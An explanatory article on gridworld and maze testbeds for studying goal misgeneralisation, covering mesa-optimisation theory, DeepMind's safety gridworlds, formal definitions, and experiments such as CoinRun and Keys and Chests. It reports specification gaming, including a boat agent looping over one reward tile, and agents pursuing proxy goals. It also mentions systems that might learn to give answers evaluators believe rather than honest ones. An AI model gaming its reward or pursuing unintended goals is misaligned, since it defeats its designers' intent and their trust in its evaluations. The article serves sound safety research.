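# Maze and gridworld testbeds for goal misgeneralisation

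## Why researchers use small grid games to study learned goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI system gets correct feedback throughout training and performs well, but then meets a new situation and competently pursues something its designers did not want. Maze and gridworld testbeds are small computer games in which researchers deliberately produce this failure to study it. A gridworld is a board of square cells, like a chessboard, on which an agent moves one cell at a time among walls and objects.

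Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, sketched an experiment of this kind in 2019. Researchers would train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end, and then put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost because it had only learned to handle small mazes, it might go to the end as intended, or it might navigate competently to the arrow. Hubinger worried most about the last outcome, because the agent would be using the skills it learned in training to pursue an objective that nobody chose.

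### Reinforcement learning on a grid

Agents in these experiments are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the current state (the walls, the objects, its own position), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses typical rules. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and it receives +50 for entering the goal cell and −1 for every step. One run of the game is an episode, which lasts at most 100 steps in that paper, and the total reward over an episode is the return. An agent that reaches the goal in eight steps gets a return of 50 − 8 = 42, and one that takes twelve steps gets 38. Researchers often also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

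An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, here usually a neural network. Training runs the agent through many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Once training stops, the reward no longer affects what the agent does, and its next move depends on the network and what it observes. The phrase "RL agent" can hide this. In the discussion under *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of proposed studies by Hubinger, he uses the phrase only for agents produced by reinforcement learning, which need not be trying to maximise their reward.

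In the small mazes, a policy that seeks exits and a policy that seeks green arrows earn exactly the same returns, so the returns cannot show which one the network has learned. Reaching the exit is the intended goal, while reaching the arrow is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. Which goal the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training method to learn one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well, and partly on luck, because the network starts from random values. An observer can tell the policies apart only after a distribution shift, a change in the kinds of situation the agent meets between training and testing. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* describes the general recipe, under the name "objective unidentifiability", as training an agent where several simple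 objectives explain the reward equally well and then testing it where they diverge.

### Wrong goals with and without internal search

Hubinger's interest in mazes grew out of a theory about what happens inside trained networks. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, for example by predicting where different routes lead and picking the best, then the network is an optimiser too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training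 algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".

The base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is whatever the trained network's own search uses to score its options. Programmers don't specify it; training finds an objective that performs well. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended. A mesa-optimiser is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either. They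 also draw an analogy to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children, though they caution against taking the analogy too far.

Hubinger expected internal search to matter for the experiment, and suggested in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* that one might need to build an optimisation procedure into the network as a layer. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did not need to do this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they used ordinary feedforward networks and a standard training algorithm. In one of their games, adapted from Hubinger's idea, a mouse learns to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner of the maze during training. When the experimenters move the cheese, the mouse ignores it and goes to the corner. The researchers state that their work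 does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it.

A network could hold many learned reactions (at this sort of junction, turn right) that together carry the mouse to the corner from almost anywhere, without storing an objective or comparing plans. From outside, the mouse would still look as if it wanted the corner. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore define the failure by behaviour and do not require an internal representation of a goal. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) reserves "inner alignment" for mesa-optimisers and calls the broader problem "objective robustness". Langosco and colleagues used that vocabulary in an early version of their work, then switched to Shah and colleagues' term, "goal misgeneralisation", which has remained in use.

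Learned search does occur in grid games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no built-in planning procedure, but the researchers found plans in its internal representations, and intervening on those plans changed its behaviour. The planning strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem at once. So a small grid agent may or may not be a mesa-optimiser, and we can't tell which just by watching it walk to a corner.

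### When the reward itself is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal because its designer rewarded the wrong behaviour. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward misspecification when they mean the faulty reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a boat race in which the agent should sail clockwise round a track. The agent earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried, A2C and Rainbow, learned to do this instead of finishing the lap.

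Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by whether the agent scores well on its reward. The dithering boat does, and a designer who notices it can rewrite the reward. An agent that walks to a misplaced green arrow scores badly, because it is still rewarded only for reaching the exit. This reward was already correct, so rewriting it wouldn't help, and the designer has to change the training mazes or something about how the network learns.

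Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward. Suppose a designer wanted the agent to reach exits but, having noticed that arrows always mark them, wrote a reward for touching arrows. Training would look the same, and the agent would fail in the same large maze, but the reward would now be at fault. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what reward the agent would receive in situations that never came up in training. In a grid game, researchers can find this out by reading a few lines of code. Real reward functions are harder to check. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward is reliable even in the rare situations where two goals diverge, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in those same situations.

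### DeepMind's gridworlds and the lava test

The boat race is one of nine environments that DeepMind released in 2017, all on grids no larger than 10 × 10. Each has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a game a specification problem if the two functions differ. If they are identical, it is a robustness problem, in which the reward is right and the difficulty is in earning it. In one specification problem, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, opens the shortest route and earns a reward of 45, but a hidden penalty cuts the performance score to 35. Pushing it sideways takes two more steps and scores 43 on both functions.

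The lava world is the robustness game closest to Hubinger's maze. The agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach the goal. It trains on one layout and is tested on another, with the bridge shifted one cell up or down. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, describe the hope that an agent would take the slightly longer safe path in a layout it had never seen. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test and A2C averaged −78.5, while any direct crossing would have scored above zero. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

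This is a capability failure, because the lava world has no second goal that the agents could have been pursuing successfully instead. They had also trained on a single layout, which can lead a network to memorise a route. Langosco and colleagues count varied training as a precondition of goal misgeneralisation because without it the agent has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation also fits awkwardly into the 2017 scheme. Since the reward is correct, the failure would count as a robustness problem, which Leike and colleagues thought less urgent. They reasoned that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because a more robust agent collects more reward, while a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to fix it. This argument does not hold for the green arrow, because an agent that follows the arrow already collects all the available reward in mazes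 where arrow and exit coincide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about levels, meaning particular layouts of the game. Levels in which pursuing the proxy loses no reward never provide a training signal against it. The pressure to correct appears only in distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy scores worse on the intended goal.

The suite is still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the nine games in its experiments. The agent receives the layouts and rules as text, with no mention of what makes an action dangerous.

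### What a grid gives the experimenter

On a grid, an experimenter can often compute the best possible behaviour exactly. In one game from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse on a 13 × 13 grid receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm finds the number of steps d from the mouse to the cheese, and the best possible return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, for example, cheese 21 steps away gives a return of at most 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Their program places walls at random and sometimes seals off the cheese, in which case the best possible return is zero and a score of zero is not a failure. The experimenter therefore looks at regret, the difference between the best possible return and the one the mouse got. The same method shows what a mouse that perfectly pursued a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner", would have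 done.

Grids also let researchers change one thing at a time. Hubinger's sketch both moved the arrow and enlarged the maze, so an agent that got lost might have failed because of the size alone. In one test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved only the cheese, which gave them 122 versions of a single maze. They then coloured each square by the return the mouse earned when the cheese was there, to map where the trained policy goes for the cheese.

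Small grid games also need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of agents separately, which nobody could do with frontier models. Researchers need many agents because random starting values can change the result, and because a study of how training shapes goals needs many different training histories. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used a "deliberately controlled toy setting" to vary those histories systematically. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in 8 × 8 mazes. Each network has 4.8 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each stage of training ran for 3 million steps. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of more than eight million test episodes.

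Leike and colleagues found their agents harder to train on small grids than one might expect, partly because random moves are a poor way to explore a grid. The agents needed a fair amount of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward. The researchers saw their games as a minimal check. An algorithm that behaves badly on a 10 × 10 board is unlikely to behave well in the real world, but passing the test does not prove that it will, since simple games leave out every problem that complexity brings. Researchers also disagree about whether goals learned on a grid resemble those of large language models.

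Hubinger worried instead that the demonstration might be too easy. If an experimenter arranges for two goals to earn identical rewards throughout training, it is unsurprising that the agent picks up the unintended one. Hubinger therefore hoped for a more natural environment, perhaps a physics sandbox, where the experimenter had not deliberately added the proxies. This objection is stronger against a bare demonstration that the failure exists than against experiments that measure which proxy the agent follows, or how much contrary evidence it needs before it gives the proxy up. The failure can also occur when the rewards are not identical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained by the usual method, on mazes drawn at random from a fixed mix, could still end up following the proxy when a small share of those mazes had penalised it.

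## Deciding what will count as goal misgeneralisation

If an experimenter moves the cheese out of the corner and the mouse fails to reach it, the mouse might have walked to the empty corner, gone round in circles, or pushed against a wall until time ran out. Only the mouse that walks to the corner seems to be pursuing a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralisation as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", which is adequate for a broad survey but covers all three cases. Experimenters need a definition that distinguishes them. The definitions in use require different measurements and sometimes classify the same agent differently.

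### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say a policy shows goal misgeneralisation when it earns low reward in the test levels and its behaviour there looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of a "device". A device is a mechanism that reacts to its inputs without optimising anything.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned this distinction into a calculation. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we predict some systems best from their mechanism and others best by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that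 chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is at the opposite end from the stone. It plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

To apply this to a grid, write τ for a trajectory, meaning the sequence of positions and moves in an episode. Langosco and colleagues compare two weighted averages:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

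p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The agent mixture p_agt(τ) averages p_agt(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing reward function R would produce trajectory τ, over the candidate reward functions, using weights η_agt(R) that the experimenter sets in advance. The device mixture p_dev(τ) does the same for fixed rules d that turn an observation into a move. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average over the test trajectories. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trajectory came from an agent as p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

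Real agents make mistakes, so the agent mixture needs a model of imperfect goal-seeking. Orseau and colleagues assume the agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the agent makes T moves, each the only best move available, the average of (1 − ε)^T is 1/(T + 1). An agent pursuing a goal therefore has a 1/21 probability of making twenty such moves towards it, whereas an agent picking directions at random would make the same twenty moves about once in a trillion attempts.

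A device's input in these experiments is little more than the kind of cell in front of it. It can run in circles or follow walls, because those behaviours need only a fixed reaction to each local view. But it can't single out one stretch of empty floor as the place to turn left. If a path contains turns that make sense only given a destination, it is improbable under every device and likely under at least one goal.

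Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid with four coloured balloons. They report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score is a better fit. Running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, while heading straight for a balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. The method doesn't require perfect play, since a clumsy walk that took 66 steps where 36 would have done still scored 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent.

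### Checking the definition on a 20 × 20 grid

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on trajectories generated with simple scripts, without training a network. They fixed a start square s and a goal square g, and began each trajectory from a random square. The recomputed column below applies the formula above to their scores, taking the logarithms as natural.

| Trajectory type | Location of the true goal | What the script does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Printed probability of an agent | Recomputed |
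|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | g, as usual | Takes the shortest path to g | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | 0.9999997 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A random square | Takes the shortest path to g anyway | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | 0.9999999 |
| Capability failure | g, as usual | Moves at random for 50 steps, but follows the old path from s to g if it meets it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | 0.047 |
| Robust | A random square | Takes the shortest path to the true goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | 0.999999998 |

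For the misgeneralising script, the gap between the two scores is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the trajectory is e^15.9, or about eight million, times as likely under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), which matches the printed 0.9999 if the researchers truncated it to four decimals.

For the capability failure, the gap is 3 in the other direction, which gives 1 / (1 + e^3) = 0.047. The table's value of 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.63. Since 72 and 69 look rounded, the true gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4, so the table is internally consistent.

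The capability failure is a much closer call than the others. Fifty random choices among four directions have a probability of 4^−50, which is a score of 69.3. The device mixture scored 69, so it predicted the lost mouse's moves about as well as random guessing would. In such cases, "device" means little more than "not an agent". Orseau and colleagues had a similar result with 100 random moves, which scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent.

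The formula also gives nearly the same result for the robust script and the misgeneralising one, since both take an efficient route to a destination. Only the low-reward condition distinguishes them.

This check shows that the formula can sort cases the researchers built to be clear. They did not compute the mixtures for the trained networks in their larger games, but instead watched the agents and proposed a goal that seemed to fit. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose. The prior is the bigger problem, because more computing power would not solve it.

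On a small grid, the obvious list of goals is every square the mouse can reach, weighted equally. But this list leaves out "collect as many keys as possible" and "go to whatever is yellow", and an agent pursuing either might be classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues met this problem when their triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for another. It scored 92.1 as an agent with a single goal and 64.5 as a device, where lower is better. When they let the agent mixture switch goals along the way, the agent score fell to 30.3. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for goal switching in their check.

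The list of devices matters just as much. If any computer program can be a device, then some device computes shortest paths to the corner, and the agent description can outscore the device description only by a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues also considered penalising slow programs, but then almost everything may look like an agent. They call their definition relative because two experimenters with different lists can watch the same mouse and reach different verdicts.

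### Asking whether the agent could have done the right thing

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without rewards, such as language models. They provisionally call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as brief training on a small amount of new data, gets it to do the task well much sooner than training from scratch would. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

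This definition and the one from Langosco and colleagues can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose the test mazes hide the cheese behind a door, and the mouse never learned to open doors. It walks efficiently to the empty corner and earns nothing. This meets both of Langosco and colleagues' conditions, since the reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the mouse could not have reached the cheese even if it had tried. An experimenter who wants to satisfy both definitions should therefore test only on levels that require the same skills as the training levels.

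One could measure capability directly by training the mouse a little longer on mazes with the cheese moved, and comparing its progress with that of a fresh network. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues set three requirements that are easier to check:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no further training in between.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
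- It achieves a near-optimal score there on some non-trivial task.

They illustrate the difference with a 3D game in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. The agent learns to do this by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it very well, moving round the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties.

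The word "non-trivial" matters because, without it, a stuck agent would count as perfectly competent at staying where it is. Shah and colleagues don't say what counts as trivial, so the experimenter has to judge.

"Near-optimal" also leaves room for judgement. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent gets +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the next monster that hits it. One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step episodes it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples, though it did not ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". An experimenter who can pick any point on that spectrum after seeing the behaviour will find a good fit more easily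 than one who had to name the goal beforehand.

### Classifying levels in advance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues name an intended goal R and a proxy goal R̃ beforehand. For each level, they ask whether pursuing R̃ could reduce the agent's return under R. The notation V^R(π; θ) means the expected return of policy π in level θ under goal R.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises V^R̃ also maximises V^R. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that maximises V^R̃ has a V^R more than C below the maximum. Every level falls into one class or the other when C = 0, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither, because at least one policy that maximises the proxy return V^R̃ falls short of the maximum V^R, but none by more than C.

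In the first of two example mazes, the mouse starts in the bottom right square of an open 3 × 3 grid. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top left corner. Neither event ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

- **Cheese in the top left corner.** The shortest route takes four moves, and there are six ways to order them. All six are best under both goals, with a return of 0.9^3 = 0.729. The maze is non-distinguishing.
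- **Cheese in the top right corner.** The cheese is now two moves straight up, so the best return is 0.9. The same six routes are still best under the proxy. One of them (up, up, left, left) happens to cross the cheese and loses nothing. The other five miss it, and a mouse that takes one of those and then stays in the corner gets 0. The maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

The second class's full name, "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", includes "possibly" because a corner-seeking mouse might happen to pass through the cheese on its way to the corner. If walls fill the centre and bottom middle squares, the only route to the corner runs through the cheese, so the maze becomes non-distinguishing even though the cheese and corner are apart.

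Whether a maze counts as distinguishing also depends on the rules of the game. If eating the cheese ended the episode, no policy in the walled maze could ever reach the corner. Every policy, including standing still, would then tie for best under the proxy, and the maze would count as distinguishing after all. An experimenter who sorts levels only by whether the cheese is in the corner will misclassify some of them.

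Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this classification to define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, for example, the proxy is penalised in one training maze in a hundred and in every test maze. They focus mainly on α close to 0 and β close to 1, and prove that a policy can then be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy in deployment.

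Their approach needs no list of all possible goals or devices, but it describes the conditions for the failure, not the failure itself. A mouse that gets stuck in every test maze also scores zero, so the experimenter still has to show that the mouse scores well on the proxy.

### How low is "low reward"?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the earlier definition by Langosco and colleagues formalises goal-directedness but not low reward. Shah and colleagues set no reference value either, although they show the score of a random agent in two of their examples.

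The choice of reference value changes what a score means. In the 3 × 3 maze with the cheese in the top right, a mouse that misses the cheese gets 0. That is 0.9 below the best possible score and the lowest score any policy could get, but it is also what the maze would yield with no mouse in it. In the sphere game, an agent that followed the wrong bot earned a large negative score, while one that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with 0 or 1. The mouse and the agent that followed the wrong bot both got low reward, but only the latter did worse than no agent at all.

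To separate catastrophic results from merely suboptimal ones, Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's performance with two values. The baseline value is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent, and the "orthogonal value" is the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to what the designer wants. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than η times the orthogonal value plus (1 − η) times the baseline value.

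The worked example is a 48 × 48 grid where human activity has already brought the environment close to a state that people like, and keeps improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 3.9, so an agent that scored 6 would have done harm by falling below the baseline, but would still be above the threshold. A maze that rewards only cheese can't show this kind of harm, because its baseline is zero and the mouse has no existing value to destroy.

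Using regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, at least requires the experimenter to state a threshold, C. But with a fixed C, missing distant cheese is less likely to count as a failure than missing nearby cheese. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheese 21 steps away is worth at most about 0.12, so never reaching it would not count as a failure at C = 0.5.

### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

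An experimenter may be sure that a mouse is pursuing something other than the cheese without knowing what. Orseau and colleagues could track this uncertainty step by step. In the run where the triangle changed course, their calculation identified the final target with certainty only after the triangle had passed the entrance to a particular corridor, because its earlier moves were consistent with more than one balloon being the target.

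The same problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability arises because different numbers can describe the same incentives. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same in every state is also consistent with any behaviour, so no observation can rule it out. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one the observer chose.

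One example is a small walled grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true, but watching the agent for longer in the same maze cannot. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If it discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, y must be worth at least γ^7 times as much as x, or about a fifth as much if γ is 0.8.

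Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange an environment without limit needs only a small number of experiments, growing with the logarithm of the number of states, to identify the reward apart from the representational ambiguity. They also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only build walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where the largest reward was 10. With a single maze, even their best method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

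These results assume that the agent behaves optimally for some fixed reward, but a trained network may not. Shah and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining goals relative to a setting. Under their definition, a model's behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and with different goals in different settings, so the model has no single true goal. Saying that a mouse "wants the corner" therefore describes its behaviour only on a particular set of test levels.

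In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They prove that when an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that answer questions, which might learn to give the answers their evaluators would believe. These are the same as honest answers as long as the evaluators make no mistakes.

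The 3 × 3 mazes show how much stricter these conditions are than those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues count two goals as substantially different only if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does very badly on the right one. The maze with the cheese in the top right fails this test because one route to the corner passes through the cheese. Friedl and colleagues don't give a number for "very badly" either.

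The strictness of Friedl and colleagues' ambiguity condition matters more for experiments. In the walled maze, a mouse can eat the cheese and stop, which is optimal for the cheese goal but not for the corner goal. The two goals therefore have different optimal policies, so the environment is no longer ambiguous under their definition, even though training there would never penalise a mouse for heading to the corner. A single distinguishing maze is also enough to end the ambiguity formally, but agents can keep following a proxy when a small share of their training mazes penalises it. The theorem also shows only that the wrong goal is possible, so researchers have to measure how often it appears.

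## Choosing an intended goal and a proxy: the published environments

To measure how often agents follow the wrong goal, an experimenter needs a game in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to the same behaviour in training but can lead to different behaviour afterwards. Langosco and colleagues distinguish four kinds of proxy. A directional proxy is a heading, such as "move right", and a location proxy is a place, such as a corner. An instrumental proxy helps the agent reach the intended goal, as a key does when it opens a chest. Under observation ambiguity, the rewarding object has several visible features, such as a colour and a shape, and the agent may learn to pursue the wrong one. Shah and colleagues added examples in which the proxy is to copy another player, or in which the agent's own success changes its surroundings until the two goals require different behaviour.

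### Direction and place: CoinRun and Maze

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite that generates each level at random so that an agent cannot memorise a fixed set. The agent starts at the left of the level, jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else affects the reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, they moved it to a random reachable place. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In a similar experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent then waited there until the episode timed out with no reward.

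Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm from Langosco and colleagues, a network with memory, and a pool of about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. In both studies, the agents learned from varied levels how to run and jump through unfamiliar terrain, but they couldn't learn whether the coin mattered because running right led to it in every training level.

An agent heading for the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident. To see how much of the test score came from such accidents, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent collected nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent that ignored coins completely would, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

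The maze game with the cheese in the upper right corner is also a modified Procgen game. The original puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues restored this rule for the test, but the mouse still went to the corner. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the mouse has to run into it, so the experimenter learns nothing about its goal. The proxy doesn't have to match the cheese's position perfectly in training. When the researchers varied that position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

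Cheese in the Corner, a version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, makes it less likely that these agents simply failed to recognise a coin or a piece of cheese in an unfamiliar place. The cheese sits in the top left corner in most or all training mazes, and each other square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese, instead of a picture. Picking out the cheese takes almost no visual skill, since it has a grid to itself. Agents trained by the usual method still went to the corner unless around a tenth of their training mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

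### A means to the goal: Keys and Chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which the proxy is a step towards the intended goal. An agent walks around a maze and picks up any key it steps on. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up the key. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests.

Barnett suggested making chests plentiful and keys scarce in training. An agent travelling to its next key would then nearly always run into a chest, so it could do well by pursuing only keys. In the test there would be many keys and few chests, and an agent that had learned to collect keys would keep collecting them for little or no reward. Barnett compared the keys to calories, which were scarce for our ancestors and which people still crave now that food is plentiful. A reader of the proposal pointed out that many people also make little effort to get more of things that used to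 be abundant, such as sunlight and company, even when they now go short of them. Chests are similar, because an agent that always stumbled on them in training never had to learn to look for them.

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, another Procgen game. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels reversed that ratio. In testing, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

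The agent opened some chests, and Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This mixed goal is hard to write as a reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who made their own version of the environment, suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. In practice, they tracked the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. Most of their training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent carrying more than 3 keys in a test level has more than it can use.

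How much does this cost the agent? If it opens the three chests at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃, its return is

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1)

where γ is the discount factor, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues set to 0.999. Suppose an efficient agent opens the chests at steps 10, 20 and 30. Its return is 2.94. An agent that first spends 60 steps gathering spare keys opens them at steps 70, 80 and 90, and its return is 2.77. It has pursued the proxy at length and lost less than 6% of the reward. The loss becomes large only if the agent is still collecting keys when the episode ends at step 128, because it then misses whole chests. An experimenter who wants the test to separate the two goals clearly therefore has to think about the time limit and the discount factor as well as the number of keys.

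An instrumental proxy also makes the best possible return harder to calculate. In the cheese mazes, a program only has to find one shortest path. Here it has to consider the different orders in which the agent might collect three keys and open three chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program compares 21,600 such orders for every level.

Barnett intended the game as a way to create a mesa-optimiser, but one reader doubted that it would provide evidence of one, because a simple rule such as stepping towards the nearest key might be enough to collect the keys. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible. This would help show which goal describes the agent better, but it would not settle the reader's question about whether the agent searches internally.

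Another reader asked why internal search should matter. The argument for danger depends only on an agent's skills carrying over to new situations while its objective does not. The first reader agreed that the game would demonstrate this failure well, and only wanted to keep that separate from the claim to have found a mesa-optimiser. Researchers who later trained agents also kept the two claims separate. Langosco and colleagues add that a mesa-optimiser could cause trouble even with the correct objective, if it pursued it by undesirable means.

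### Shifts that the agent brings about: monsters and trees

In the games above, the experimenter rearranges the levels between training and testing. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episode, and the agent's own actions caused the other differences between training and testing.

The agent collects apples for reward and uses shields against monsters. The 14 × 14 board starts with five of each. The agent sees the whole board and can carry up to ten shields. Monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't reliably outrun them. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and switch to apples once they are gone.

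Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept favouring shields in the 200-step test, even after destroying all the monsters. Those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

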